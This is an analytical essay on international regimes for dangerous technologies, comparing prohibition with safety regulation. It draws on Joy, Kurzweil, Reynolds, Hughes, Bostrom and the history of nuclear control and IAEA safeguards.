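# Global institutions for emerging technologies: safety regulation or prohibition

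## The choice between banning a technology and regulating it

Some technologies can cause harm that no single state can contain, and many of them also bring large benefits. Governments that want to control such a technology together have two broad kinds of international regime to choose from. A safety regime allows the technology on conditions such as standards, licences, reporting and inspection. A prohibition regime forbids the technology, a product of it or some use of it. Governments have tried both, with very uneven results, for nuclear energy, biological and chemical weapons, and gases that damage the ozone layer.

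Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, is a much-discussed argument for prohibition. Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research, including the pursuit of some knowledge. He called this step "relinquishment".

### Joy's case for relinquishment

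Joy says his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil expected people to merge with intelligent machines and gave Joy part of a forthcoming book on the subject. Joy became convinced that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

Joy singled out three fields whose products could copy themselves: genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom or molecule by molecule. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered microbe or a self-copying machine could keep multiplying after its release. In genetics, Joy feared a man-made plague released by an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory. In nanotechnology, he feared "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product, including copies of themselves, and might spread until they had consumed the living world. He thought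 assemblers were likely within twenty years, but they remain hypothetical in 2026. In robotics, he expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and soon afterwards a robot species that people could not compete with.

He worried about access as much as replication. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and closely guarded information, and the chemical and biological weapons programmes of the twentieth century tended to be large. The new fields would need neither large plants nor rare materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage. Companies were also doing most of the work, for profit and in competition with one another.

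Joy concluded in favour of relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that escaping into space would abandon most people on Earth, and that the dangers might follow those who left. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, and he thought shields against robots and engineered organisms would have similar side effects. This part of the essay is thin, because Joy barely discusses shields against engineered disease separately, though vaccines and drugs are familiar examples, and he dismisses government regulation in a footnote as "not a comforting thought".

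Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons cost a great deal to invent but very little to copy, so inventing them would arm one's enemies. Treaties against biological weapons followed in 1972 and against chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that the new fields would be harder to police because their civil and military uses are hard to separate. He wanted monitoring of the kind suited to biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, even though it would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted an ethical code for scientists and a duty to report wrongdoing, but he did not say which experiments should stop.

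### The first replies

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. One could renounce all modern technology, which was the programme of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. One could instead renounce whole fields such as nanotechnology, or only particular designs and practices. Kurzweil supported the last option, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

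Kurzweil argued against banning whole fields. He said a government could not close nanotechnology like a single project, because it results from engineers in many industries making things smaller. He thought a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise to themselves, and deprive patients of the treatments that the same research promised. His examples of narrower limits came from nanotechnologists. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that researchers build nothing able to replicate in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator carries no instructions and must fetch them from a secure central server, so that the server's operators can stop the copying. Kurzweil conceded that this cannot work in biology, where each organism carries its own genetic code. That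 is a serious gap, since he considered engineered germs the most immediate danger.

Kurzweil added regulators, surveillance by law enforcement and technical defences to his list, and he offered the computer virus as a test case. Viruses copy themselves, and people had feared that they would destroy the networks, but he said defences had kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computing, a figure for which he gave no calculation. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill, he answered that a lethal threat would provoke a much stronger response. That may be true, but the makers of antivirus software learned from many attacks that almost everyone survived, and an engineered pandemic might not give defenders the same chance to learn.

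Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee and a Foresight board member, focused his reply on timing. In a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he argued that dangerous uses may have the advantage while a technology is young and that defences catch up as it matures. He said limits on research would slow the defences and lengthen the "window of vulnerability". Foresight Institute's *Reynolds advocates faster nano/AI R&D for safety reasons* quotes his later examples: war rockets came before missile interceptors, and biological warfare came before antibiotics.

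Reynolds's argument holds only if bans delay defenders more than attackers, a premise he leaves unstated. The window lasts from when someone can build the weapon until others can stop it, so a ban that delayed both events by ten years would move the window without lengthening it. Reynolds had reason to think bans would delay defenders more, because defenders obey the law.

Reynolds and Kopel (2000), in *Wait a Nano-Second…*, drew their evidence from the treaty that Joy admired. Before the ban on biological weapons, they write, the American and Soviet programmes had advanced at a similar pace, and both governments gave them low priority. After the ban, the Soviet Union set up a new organisation, Biopreparat, and stockpiled smallpox bred for virulence. Because the Americans were likely to comply, a secret programme now promised a decisive advantage. The episode shows that a ban can raise the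 reward for cheating, though not how large the Soviet programme would have grown without a treaty. Reynolds and Kopel also acknowledge that the weapons were never used, which they attribute to politics and culture.

Reynolds later widened the case. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, an article he had first published in an earlier version in 2002, lists four obstacles to a nanotechnology ban:

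- *Definition.* A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the research leading up to them lawful. A broad ban would catch chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.
- *Concealment.* The main tools are computers and special microscopes that laboratories often build for themselves. Inspectors would have nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to look for.
- *Bureaucracy.* Officials would have to approve any research near the forbidden zone in advance, which would slow honest laboratories and miss hidden ones.
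- *Perfection.* A ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of the research might do no good, because the few projects left, in the hands of rogue states, would hold a monopoly.

The last point is the strongest, but its force depends on the technology. If one hidden laboratory can threaten everyone, as with a self-replicating weapon, a ban that some laboratories evade may be worthless. If harm grows with the amount of activity, as with pollution, stopping most of the activity prevents most of the harm. Rogue laboratories would ignore licences too, and Reynolds concedes that determined offenders can get round limits on access. The advantage he can claim for modest regulation, which he preferred, is that law-abiding countries would already have the technology when they needed a countermeasure.

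Others doubted that anyone could carry out a global ban or choose what to ban. Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argues that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is comparatively easy to detect, and that enforcing relinquishment by coercion would produce a "frightening dystopia". The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, argued that people still cannot agree whether cars were on balance a good thing, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to forgo. His objection also applies to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, which requires someone to identify the dangerous designs beforehand.

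Joy seems to have wavered. Reynolds cites an October 2000 press report in which Joy qualified his call, and a February 2001 report in which he again suggested that science might have to stop manipulating genes, even if a child died for lack of a therapy.

### What a ban can cover

A total ban is easier to check than a licensing system, as long as the forbidden thing is easy to see. For example, a town worried about fireworks could ban them, or it could license displays, set a minimum distance from the crowd and send a fire officer to watch. A flash in the sky is enough to show that someone has broken the ban, but under licensing the officer has to judge whether the operator kept to the conditions.

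Like states, the council also has to decide how much to ban. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) answers Joy by proposing a global technology regulator and notes that the campaigning organisation ETC Group wanted to halt all nanotechnology research, a much broader ban than most.

| What the rule forbids | In the town | In technology |
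|---|---|---|
| A purpose | Firing rockets at people | The 1972 convention against biological weapons, which leaves medical work on the same germs lawful |
| A product | Rockets above a certain size | The proposed rule, which Kurzweil supported, against machines able to replicate in the wild |
| A line of research | Experiments with new powders | The relinquishment that Joy had in mind |
| A whole field | All work with pyrotechnics, flares and stage effects included | ETC Group's proposed halt to nanotechnology research |

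International agreements often mix permission and prohibition. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) defines international institutions as explicit, negotiated arrangements that "prescribe, proscribe, and/or authorize behavior", so a single institution can both ban and permit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that accepted a ban on nuclear weapons.

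Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, studied purer prohibitions, such as the worldwide bans on piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking, which states have written into international law and their own criminal codes. He traces such bans partly to the failure of countries acting alone or in pairs, and partly to moral and religious feeling. He argues that a ban's success depends on commitment, resources and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. A ban on Joy's technologies would be hard to enforce, for the reasons Joy gave. Unlike hijacking, these technologies also have peaceful uses that a ban would have to spare.

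### Five questions for any regime

Koremenos and colleagues compare institutions by their membership, scope, centralisation, voting rules and flexibility. For a dangerous technology, much of this amounts to five practical questions: what the rules forbid, who joins, how the parties check compliance, what happens to violators and how the rules change. Later sections cover these questions for each case.

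The line between permitted and forbidden work is hardest to draw for dual-use technology, which has both beneficial and destructive uses. Reynolds gives the example of a molecular device that destroys cancer cells but could destroy nerve cells if given a different target. Banning the device would deprive patients of a treatment, while banning only its harmful use would require inspectors to find out what its owners intend. Joy wrote that verification becomes more difficult in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work.

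Ideally, every state would join an agreement, because states left outside can undermine its rules. Koremenos and colleagues argue that states stay in an agreement only if they gain from it over the long run, so negotiators add inducements, such as access to nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The number of members matters less than coverage, the share of the dangerous activity that takes place where the rules apply.

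A United Nations paper describes three phases of verification, or checking compliance: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the information, and judging whether a party has kept its obligations. The last phase is political as well as technical, since governments may dispute what a finding means. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, compares verification to checking tickets on a train, which most passengers accept without feeling accused. The inspector catches some cheats, deters others and reassures those who paid. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* describes methods such as cameras in key facilities, tests of air, water or soil for traces of forbidden work, and observers who watch weapons being dismantled. All of these work best on things that stay in one place or leave a trace.

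Someone has to act on the violations inspectors find, and most international organisations leave punishment to their members. In world trade, a central panel rules on the dispute, and the injured country then retaliates within set limits. Such a system works only if the countries expected to punish violators have reason to do so despite the burden.

Punishment can also come too late if a state breaks or leaves an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond, which is known as breakout. The Soviet germ programme was a secret breach, but a state can also leave lawfully. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Whether a notice period is long enough depends on how fast a state can build what was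 banned and how fast its rivals can respond. The treaty's verification arrangements also expired in 2001 while the ban continued, which made later accusations of cheating harder to settle, according to the arms-control newsletter *Trust & Verify* (2018).

Rules also become outdated, especially quickly in a young field. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish escape clauses, which let a member deal with a sudden problem while the agreement stays in force, from provisions that reopen the agreement itself. Commodity agreements, for example, typically lapse after five to seven years unless the parties renegotiate. A moratorium applies the same idea to a ban, which lasts for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

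Negotiators can also choose how binding to make the rules. Hard law sets precise, legally binding duties, usually with a court or other body to interpret them, while soft law consists of standards, codes and guidelines that are not legally binding. States agree to soft law more readily because they give up less sovereignty and can revise it more easily when the science is uncertain. Reynolds thought it could reach further than statutes in a research community, where colleagues notice misconduct that no official would see, and Joy's code of ethics for scientists relied on the same mechanism. Reynolds did not think soft law was sufficient alone, and a professional code would hardly restrain the secret state programmes that he and Kopel had warned about.

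## James Hughes's 2007 proposal for a global technology regulator

James Hughes, of the public policy programme at Trinity College in Connecticut, welcomed professional codes as a way to gain time, but he did not think that codes, or national laws alone, could contain technologies that might threaten everyone. He thought the bans Joy proposed were hopeless. He proposed international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories in every country, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

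Hughes shared Joy's fears. He pointed to Australian researchers who had set out to make a contraceptive virus for mice and had instead created a mousepox virus with a death rate of 100 per cent. He was less worried about self-copying nanomachines. By one estimate they could consume the planet's living matter in about a week, but he noted that they would probably starve, overheat or spread slowly enough for people to respond. He still thought that even a slight chance of such a disaster called for dramatic action.

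### The case against bans

Hughes gave four reasons for rejecting bans on whole technologies:

- *Governments would refuse.* After the Second World War many scientists wanted every country to renounce nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers believed they needed the weapons, and no international body could have made them disarm.
- *Earlier attempts had failed.* Nuclear and biological technologies have valuable peaceful uses, so governments had never agreed to prohibit them completely. The only progress Hughes saw, and he called it slight, came from agencies that permit peaceful work while looking for hidden weapons programmes.
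- *Defenders need the research.* Like Reynolds, Hughes thought a ban would hold back defenders, since scientists who develop vaccines against smallpox or anthrax have to work with the germs.
- *Nature is dangerous too.* The same research could protect people from new diseases, asteroid impacts and rapid climate change. Over several decades, Hughes thought, giving it up might be riskier than continuing.

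These are strong reasons against banning a whole field, but much weaker ones against narrow bans such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which allows medical research. Hughes says little about the chemical weapons treaty, which combines a ban with inspections.

Hughes makes two errors about the regimes he uses as evidence. He writes that the main task of the International Atomic Energy Agency has been the safety of nuclear power. The agency's statutory aim is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", as quoted by Adam Thierer (2023) in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. Hughes also treats developing countries' requests for help with biotechnology during talks on biological weapons as an obstacle. The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that such help may be necessary to get inspectors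 in.

Hughes also writes, incorrectly, that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. It rejected a draft protocol that year that would have added inspections, and it remains a party to the convention. The correction weakens his argument, because the United States kept the ban while refusing inspections.

### How the regulator would work

Hughes thought existing international rules were too weak to build on without new powers. The Codex Alimentarius, a United Nations body for food standards, issues voluntary guidelines on genetically modified crops. The UN Security Council requires states to keep weapons technology away from terrorists, but Hughes believed most states failed to bring their laws into line with such agreements. He found a better model in copyright and patents, where states face sanctions if they don't act against firms that break the rules.

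Hughes's proposed agencies would inspect both military and private laboratories. He accepted that inspectors would miss a great deal, since dangerous biology or nanotechnology needs far less space than a nuclear weapons programme. He therefore wanted automated global surveillance. Satellites would look for the heat of runaway nanomachines, and the World Health Organization's outbreak network would identify new diseases. People who fight computer viruses would work with the police and the military to watch for software that had begun to act on its own. He considered the idea of a "facility" irrelevant to AI research, a view that is now outdated because today's leading systems depend on enormous data centres.

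For biology, Hughes took up a proposal by the Harvard geneticist George Church to regulate DNA synthesisers, the machines that make genetic material to order. Each machine would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell only to approved laboratories, and an international authority would keep a register. Laboratories everywhere would also have to account for their specimens, keep records, and train and vet their staff.

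The most intrusive part of the proposal covered scientific publishing. Authorities would monitor journals for dangerous research, and national and international officials would review some papers before publication and remove passages. An American biosecurity advisory board already existed, but it covered only federally funded work, and Hughes wanted rules for private and university researchers too. He noted that Joy and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about relinquishment, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza genome in 2005 and called for international agreements to limit such publication.

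Hughes proposed public spending on defences alongside these controls. Companies earn little by preventing a disaster that may never happen, and the American Bioshield programme, which began in 2004, had struggled to interest drug firms in vaccines against biological weapons. He called for national and international research funds, and a tax on firms that profit from potentially catastrophic technologies. He answered critics who feared that regulation would stifle research by arguing that most twentieth-century innovation had come from large laboratories that already worked under regulation.

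Hughes's plan is less of an alternative to prohibition than he suggests. A synthesiser that is designed not to make certain pathogens enforces a ban on a product, and an official who removes part of a paper enforces a ban on sharing knowledge. Hughes rejects only the closing of whole fields, which Kurzweil had also rejected.

### Whether governments would agree

Hughes sees two main obstacles to international control. Governments do not want to give up a technology's benefits, and neither governments nor companies want to open their laboratories to inspectors. A regulator has an advantage over a ban because it lets the work continue, which largely avoids the first obstacle. But it makes the second worse, since Hughes says the monitoring would have to be even more invasive than nuclear inspection.

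Hughes's own examples suggest that secrecy would determine whether a global regulator could work. He writes that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections under their nuclear arms treaties, and that both had refused to let international agencies investigate biodefence laboratories freely. Governments that guarded weapons programmes so closely, even after agreeing to limit or abandon the weapons, would hardly open their most profitable industries to stricter inspection. Hughes cites a 2004 plan for monitoring biotechnology plants without exposing trade secrets, but he adds that cheats can deceive any such system.

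Hughes concedes that his proposal "may sound as quixotic as" the abolition of the technologies, and nineteen years after the chapter appeared, no such regulator exists. He argues that politics can change suddenly, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed, and that a worldwide popular movement could force governments and companies to give way. Joy could make the same argument, because a movement strong enough to impose a world inspectorate might also be strong enough to impose a ban.

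Hughes also wanted the regulator in place before the threats emerged. That is sensible if the first disaster could be too destructive to recover from, but it means asking governments to give up secrets because of a danger they have not yet seen.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Hughes did not say how dangerous a technology must be before ordinary government cannot cope with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered an answer in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but he regards this difficulty as luck. If bombs had been easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would have failed once someone leaked or rediscovered the secret. A ban on glass and batteries would have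 required police raids and constant surveillance, and many cities would still have been destroyed.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

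- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable, and warned against relying too much on governance.

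Three of Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability arise from what people or states choose to do, and each calls for a different response. The fourth comes from a technology whose danger its inventors overlook.

| The danger | Bostrom's example | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Close policing in every state, and a global authority to deal with states that refuse |
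| Powerful states gain by striking first | A nuclear attack that the victim cannot answer | A global authority that can disarm states and inspect them |
| Many people gain from acts that together cause disaster | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than the real one | A global authority that makes every state cut emissions, with ordinary enforcement at home |

Universal surveillance matters most in the first case. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which today would mean over 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, arresting them afterwards would achieve little. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost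 about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the would-be destroyers to change their minds would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He does not know how many of them a disaster would require, and his uncertainty covers several powers of ten. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range of three to six powers. If each power of ten is equally likely, the risk falls by the same percentage.

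Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology even more firmly than Hughes, because he regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He supports narrow limits. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making nuclear bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective technologies, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, relative to dangerous ones. Global policing would let most other research continue.

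He is more specific than Hughes about timing. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits that this would create a ready-made tool for a future dictator.

### Objections to a world authority

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the law professor Craig Lerner argues that a global authority is neither likely nor desirable. Countries expect different gains and losses from the same technology, and those with the most to gain from AI or nanotechnology will not give up control of it. He also fears that a single institution would silence dissent and concentrate on the wrong threat, recalling that very few analysts foresaw the fall of the Soviet Union.

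Lerner uses arithmetic to argue for separate national efforts. If ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. That is a good reason to have many laboratories looking for a vaccine. But if ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous germ, the chance of at least one release is also about 65 per cent. Bostrom makes the general point in a note, writing that when many people can each take a harmful step alone, someone almost certainly will. Decentralisation therefore helps the search for defences but makes it harder to restrain harmful work, which would be a regulator's main job.

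Lerner's stronger objection concerns accountability. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who would vote for a world authority or how the votes would be counted. Its officials could claim to act for humanity while answering to nobody. His model of accountable action is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but the government hid that project from the public and most of Congress. National accountability is also incomplete, because voters in one country cannot remove a foreign government whose laboratories start a pandemic.

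A world authority might also become a tyranny. Lerner suggests that this could itself be a global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom shares the worry. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Hughes replies that open societies make technology easier to control. He thinks the main dangers come from secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed states, while in democracies trade unions and campaigners can investigate and raise the alarm. This is a good reason to want more open societies, but it leaves open how inspectors would enter the closed ones and who would restrain the inspectors.

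Bostrom addresses abuse more directly. He proposes "structured transparency", in which the system works only with the consent of several independent parties and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He does not know whether such safeguards would work in practice. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. If the only goal were to prevent devastation, he says, one dominant superpower could in theory do so by imposing order in an emergency. Most of humanity would then have no say, which is the outcome Lerner fears.

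In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about real terrorists, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the number of such people would raise the risk only modestly. But the effect would still matter if the surveillance failed to catch the newly radicalised.

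Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls global regulation of AI "both unwise and unlikely to work". He asks who would fund and run a worldwide surveillance system, and doubts that every government would let outsiders watch its scientists. The same science often has good and bad uses, so monitors would have to watch nearly all of it, and researchers might abandon work that would have made people safer. He points out that China and Russia can block action in the UN Security Council, and that more than thirty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The landmine example is mixed, since most states did join.

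Thierer overstates Bostrom's position when he writes that Bostrom considers mass surveillance worth the sacrifice. In his paper, Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He argues that the case for surveillance and global governance grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks mass destruction is very unlikely to become easy can accept his whole analysis and still reject both.

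### Narrower measures

Lerner and Thierer both prefer voluntary rules. Lerner recommends that computer scientists adopt guidelines like those that biologists drew up at Asilomar in California in 1975. Earlier in the same article, however, he doubts that scientists worldwide would give up pioneering experiments to follow voluntary codes when the rewards are so large. Thierer wants constant dialogue, professional standards and agreements among small groups of countries. He also wants the United States to match the capabilities of its adversaries. Matching them might deter a hostile government, but it would not deal with the individuals Bostrom describes as impossible to deter.

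Ćirković would start earlier by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people could find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. A reliable map would make narrow bans much easier to design and address Dertouzos's complaint that nobody can judge inventions in advance. It would also show attackers where to look, so governments might have to keep parts of it secret.

Bostrom suggests beginning with partial measures in biotechnology. Governments could require licences for amateur genetic engineering, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesisers. This would be easier to police than Church's register of machines in laboratories around the world. Such measures work only while a weapon requires equipment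 or skills that few people have, so they would not stop someone from making a bomb out of glass and a battery.

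## Nuclear energy: safeguards instead of abolition

Unlike Bostrom's imaginary bombs, real nuclear weapons depend on uranium, and the first detailed plan for controlling them relied on that fact. Early in 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, gave the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would fail if it were enforced by inspection alone.

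### International ownership

The consultants first tried to design inspections for a ban. They gave up because peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, another bomb material. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government intended.

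By one estimate, an enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job and thought an agency that only did policing would soon know less than the engineers it inspected. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or run everything dangerous. They defined an activity as dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, produce enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turn either into a weapon. Mines, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and research on explosives would belong to the authority. Countries and companies could hold licences for safer work, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations.

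Under this plan, a government that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not need to determine its intentions. The plan was both a prohibition and a safety regime, since it barred states from the dangerous work and licensed them to do the rest.

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* drew part of the line between safe and dangerous activities in the wrong place. It counted certain power reactors as safe if their fuel was "denatured", or mixed with other isotopes that made it hard to use in a bomb. This works for uranium, but the International Atomic Energy Agency now treats nearly all plutonium as usable in weapons. The consultants had expected such mistakes and wanted the proposed international authority to keep redrawing the line.

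### Baruch's sanctions and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman as the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and added penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. No state could veto the punishment. Baruch estimated that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be no time for long debates. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

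The order of events was just as contentious. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the authority first had to be able to ensure that nobody else could build a bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, with controls to be settled afterwards. *501.BC Atomic/6–2246* (Smith, 1946), a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, recorded the proposal.

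The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Soviet leaders could also expect Western countries to outvote them in any body without a veto. But they gave some ground on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

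The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, the Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. A Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

A different timetable would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American ones. This is one diplomat's recollection, but it fits what both governments did.

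### The bargain that replaced it

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious arrangement in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries with nuclear technology would share it for power, medicine and farming, and an international agency would help ensure that nobody used it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and monitor its use.

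The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept the agency's safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check whether material stays in peaceful use. In return, these parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A party can leave on the same grounds as in the 1987 missile treaty, but with three months' notice instead of six.

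The treaty left mines, reactors and enrichment plants under national control. The 1946 consultants had called the chances of safety under such an arrangement "hopeless", so the decades since the treaty have been a test of that prediction.

### How safeguards work

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The agency uses the designs to divide each plant into areas and to choose where to measure what goes in and out. For each area, inspectors can then check the operator's books with a simple sum:

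*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

An operator who wanted to hide a theft could understate the receipts, or overstate the shipments or the closing stock. Inspectors therefore weigh containers, take samples for analysis and compare the books of neighbouring areas, since a false shipment from one area would need a matching false receipt in the next. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. If the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a break, inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

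The agency plans this work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
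| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components assume that it has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors visit a store of separated plutonium more often than a store of fresh power-station fuel because the plutonium could be converted sooner.

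Measurement is never exact, and the error matters most at the largest plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant, built to extract plutonium from used fuel, could separate up to 8,000 kilograms a year, according to Greenpeace's *Risks to soar with new Japanese nuclear plant* (2002). If a plant of this size could measure its yearly flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This would not mean that anyone had taken plutonium, but the plant's accounts alone could not rule it out.

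Inspectors also have to avoid constant false alarms. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and they want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft with only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, which is more than 260 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities. Balancing the accounts every month helps, because 1 per cent of a month's flow is less than 7 kilograms. But if the instruments err in the same direction each month, the errors still add up to 80 kilograms over the year. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors permanently on site.

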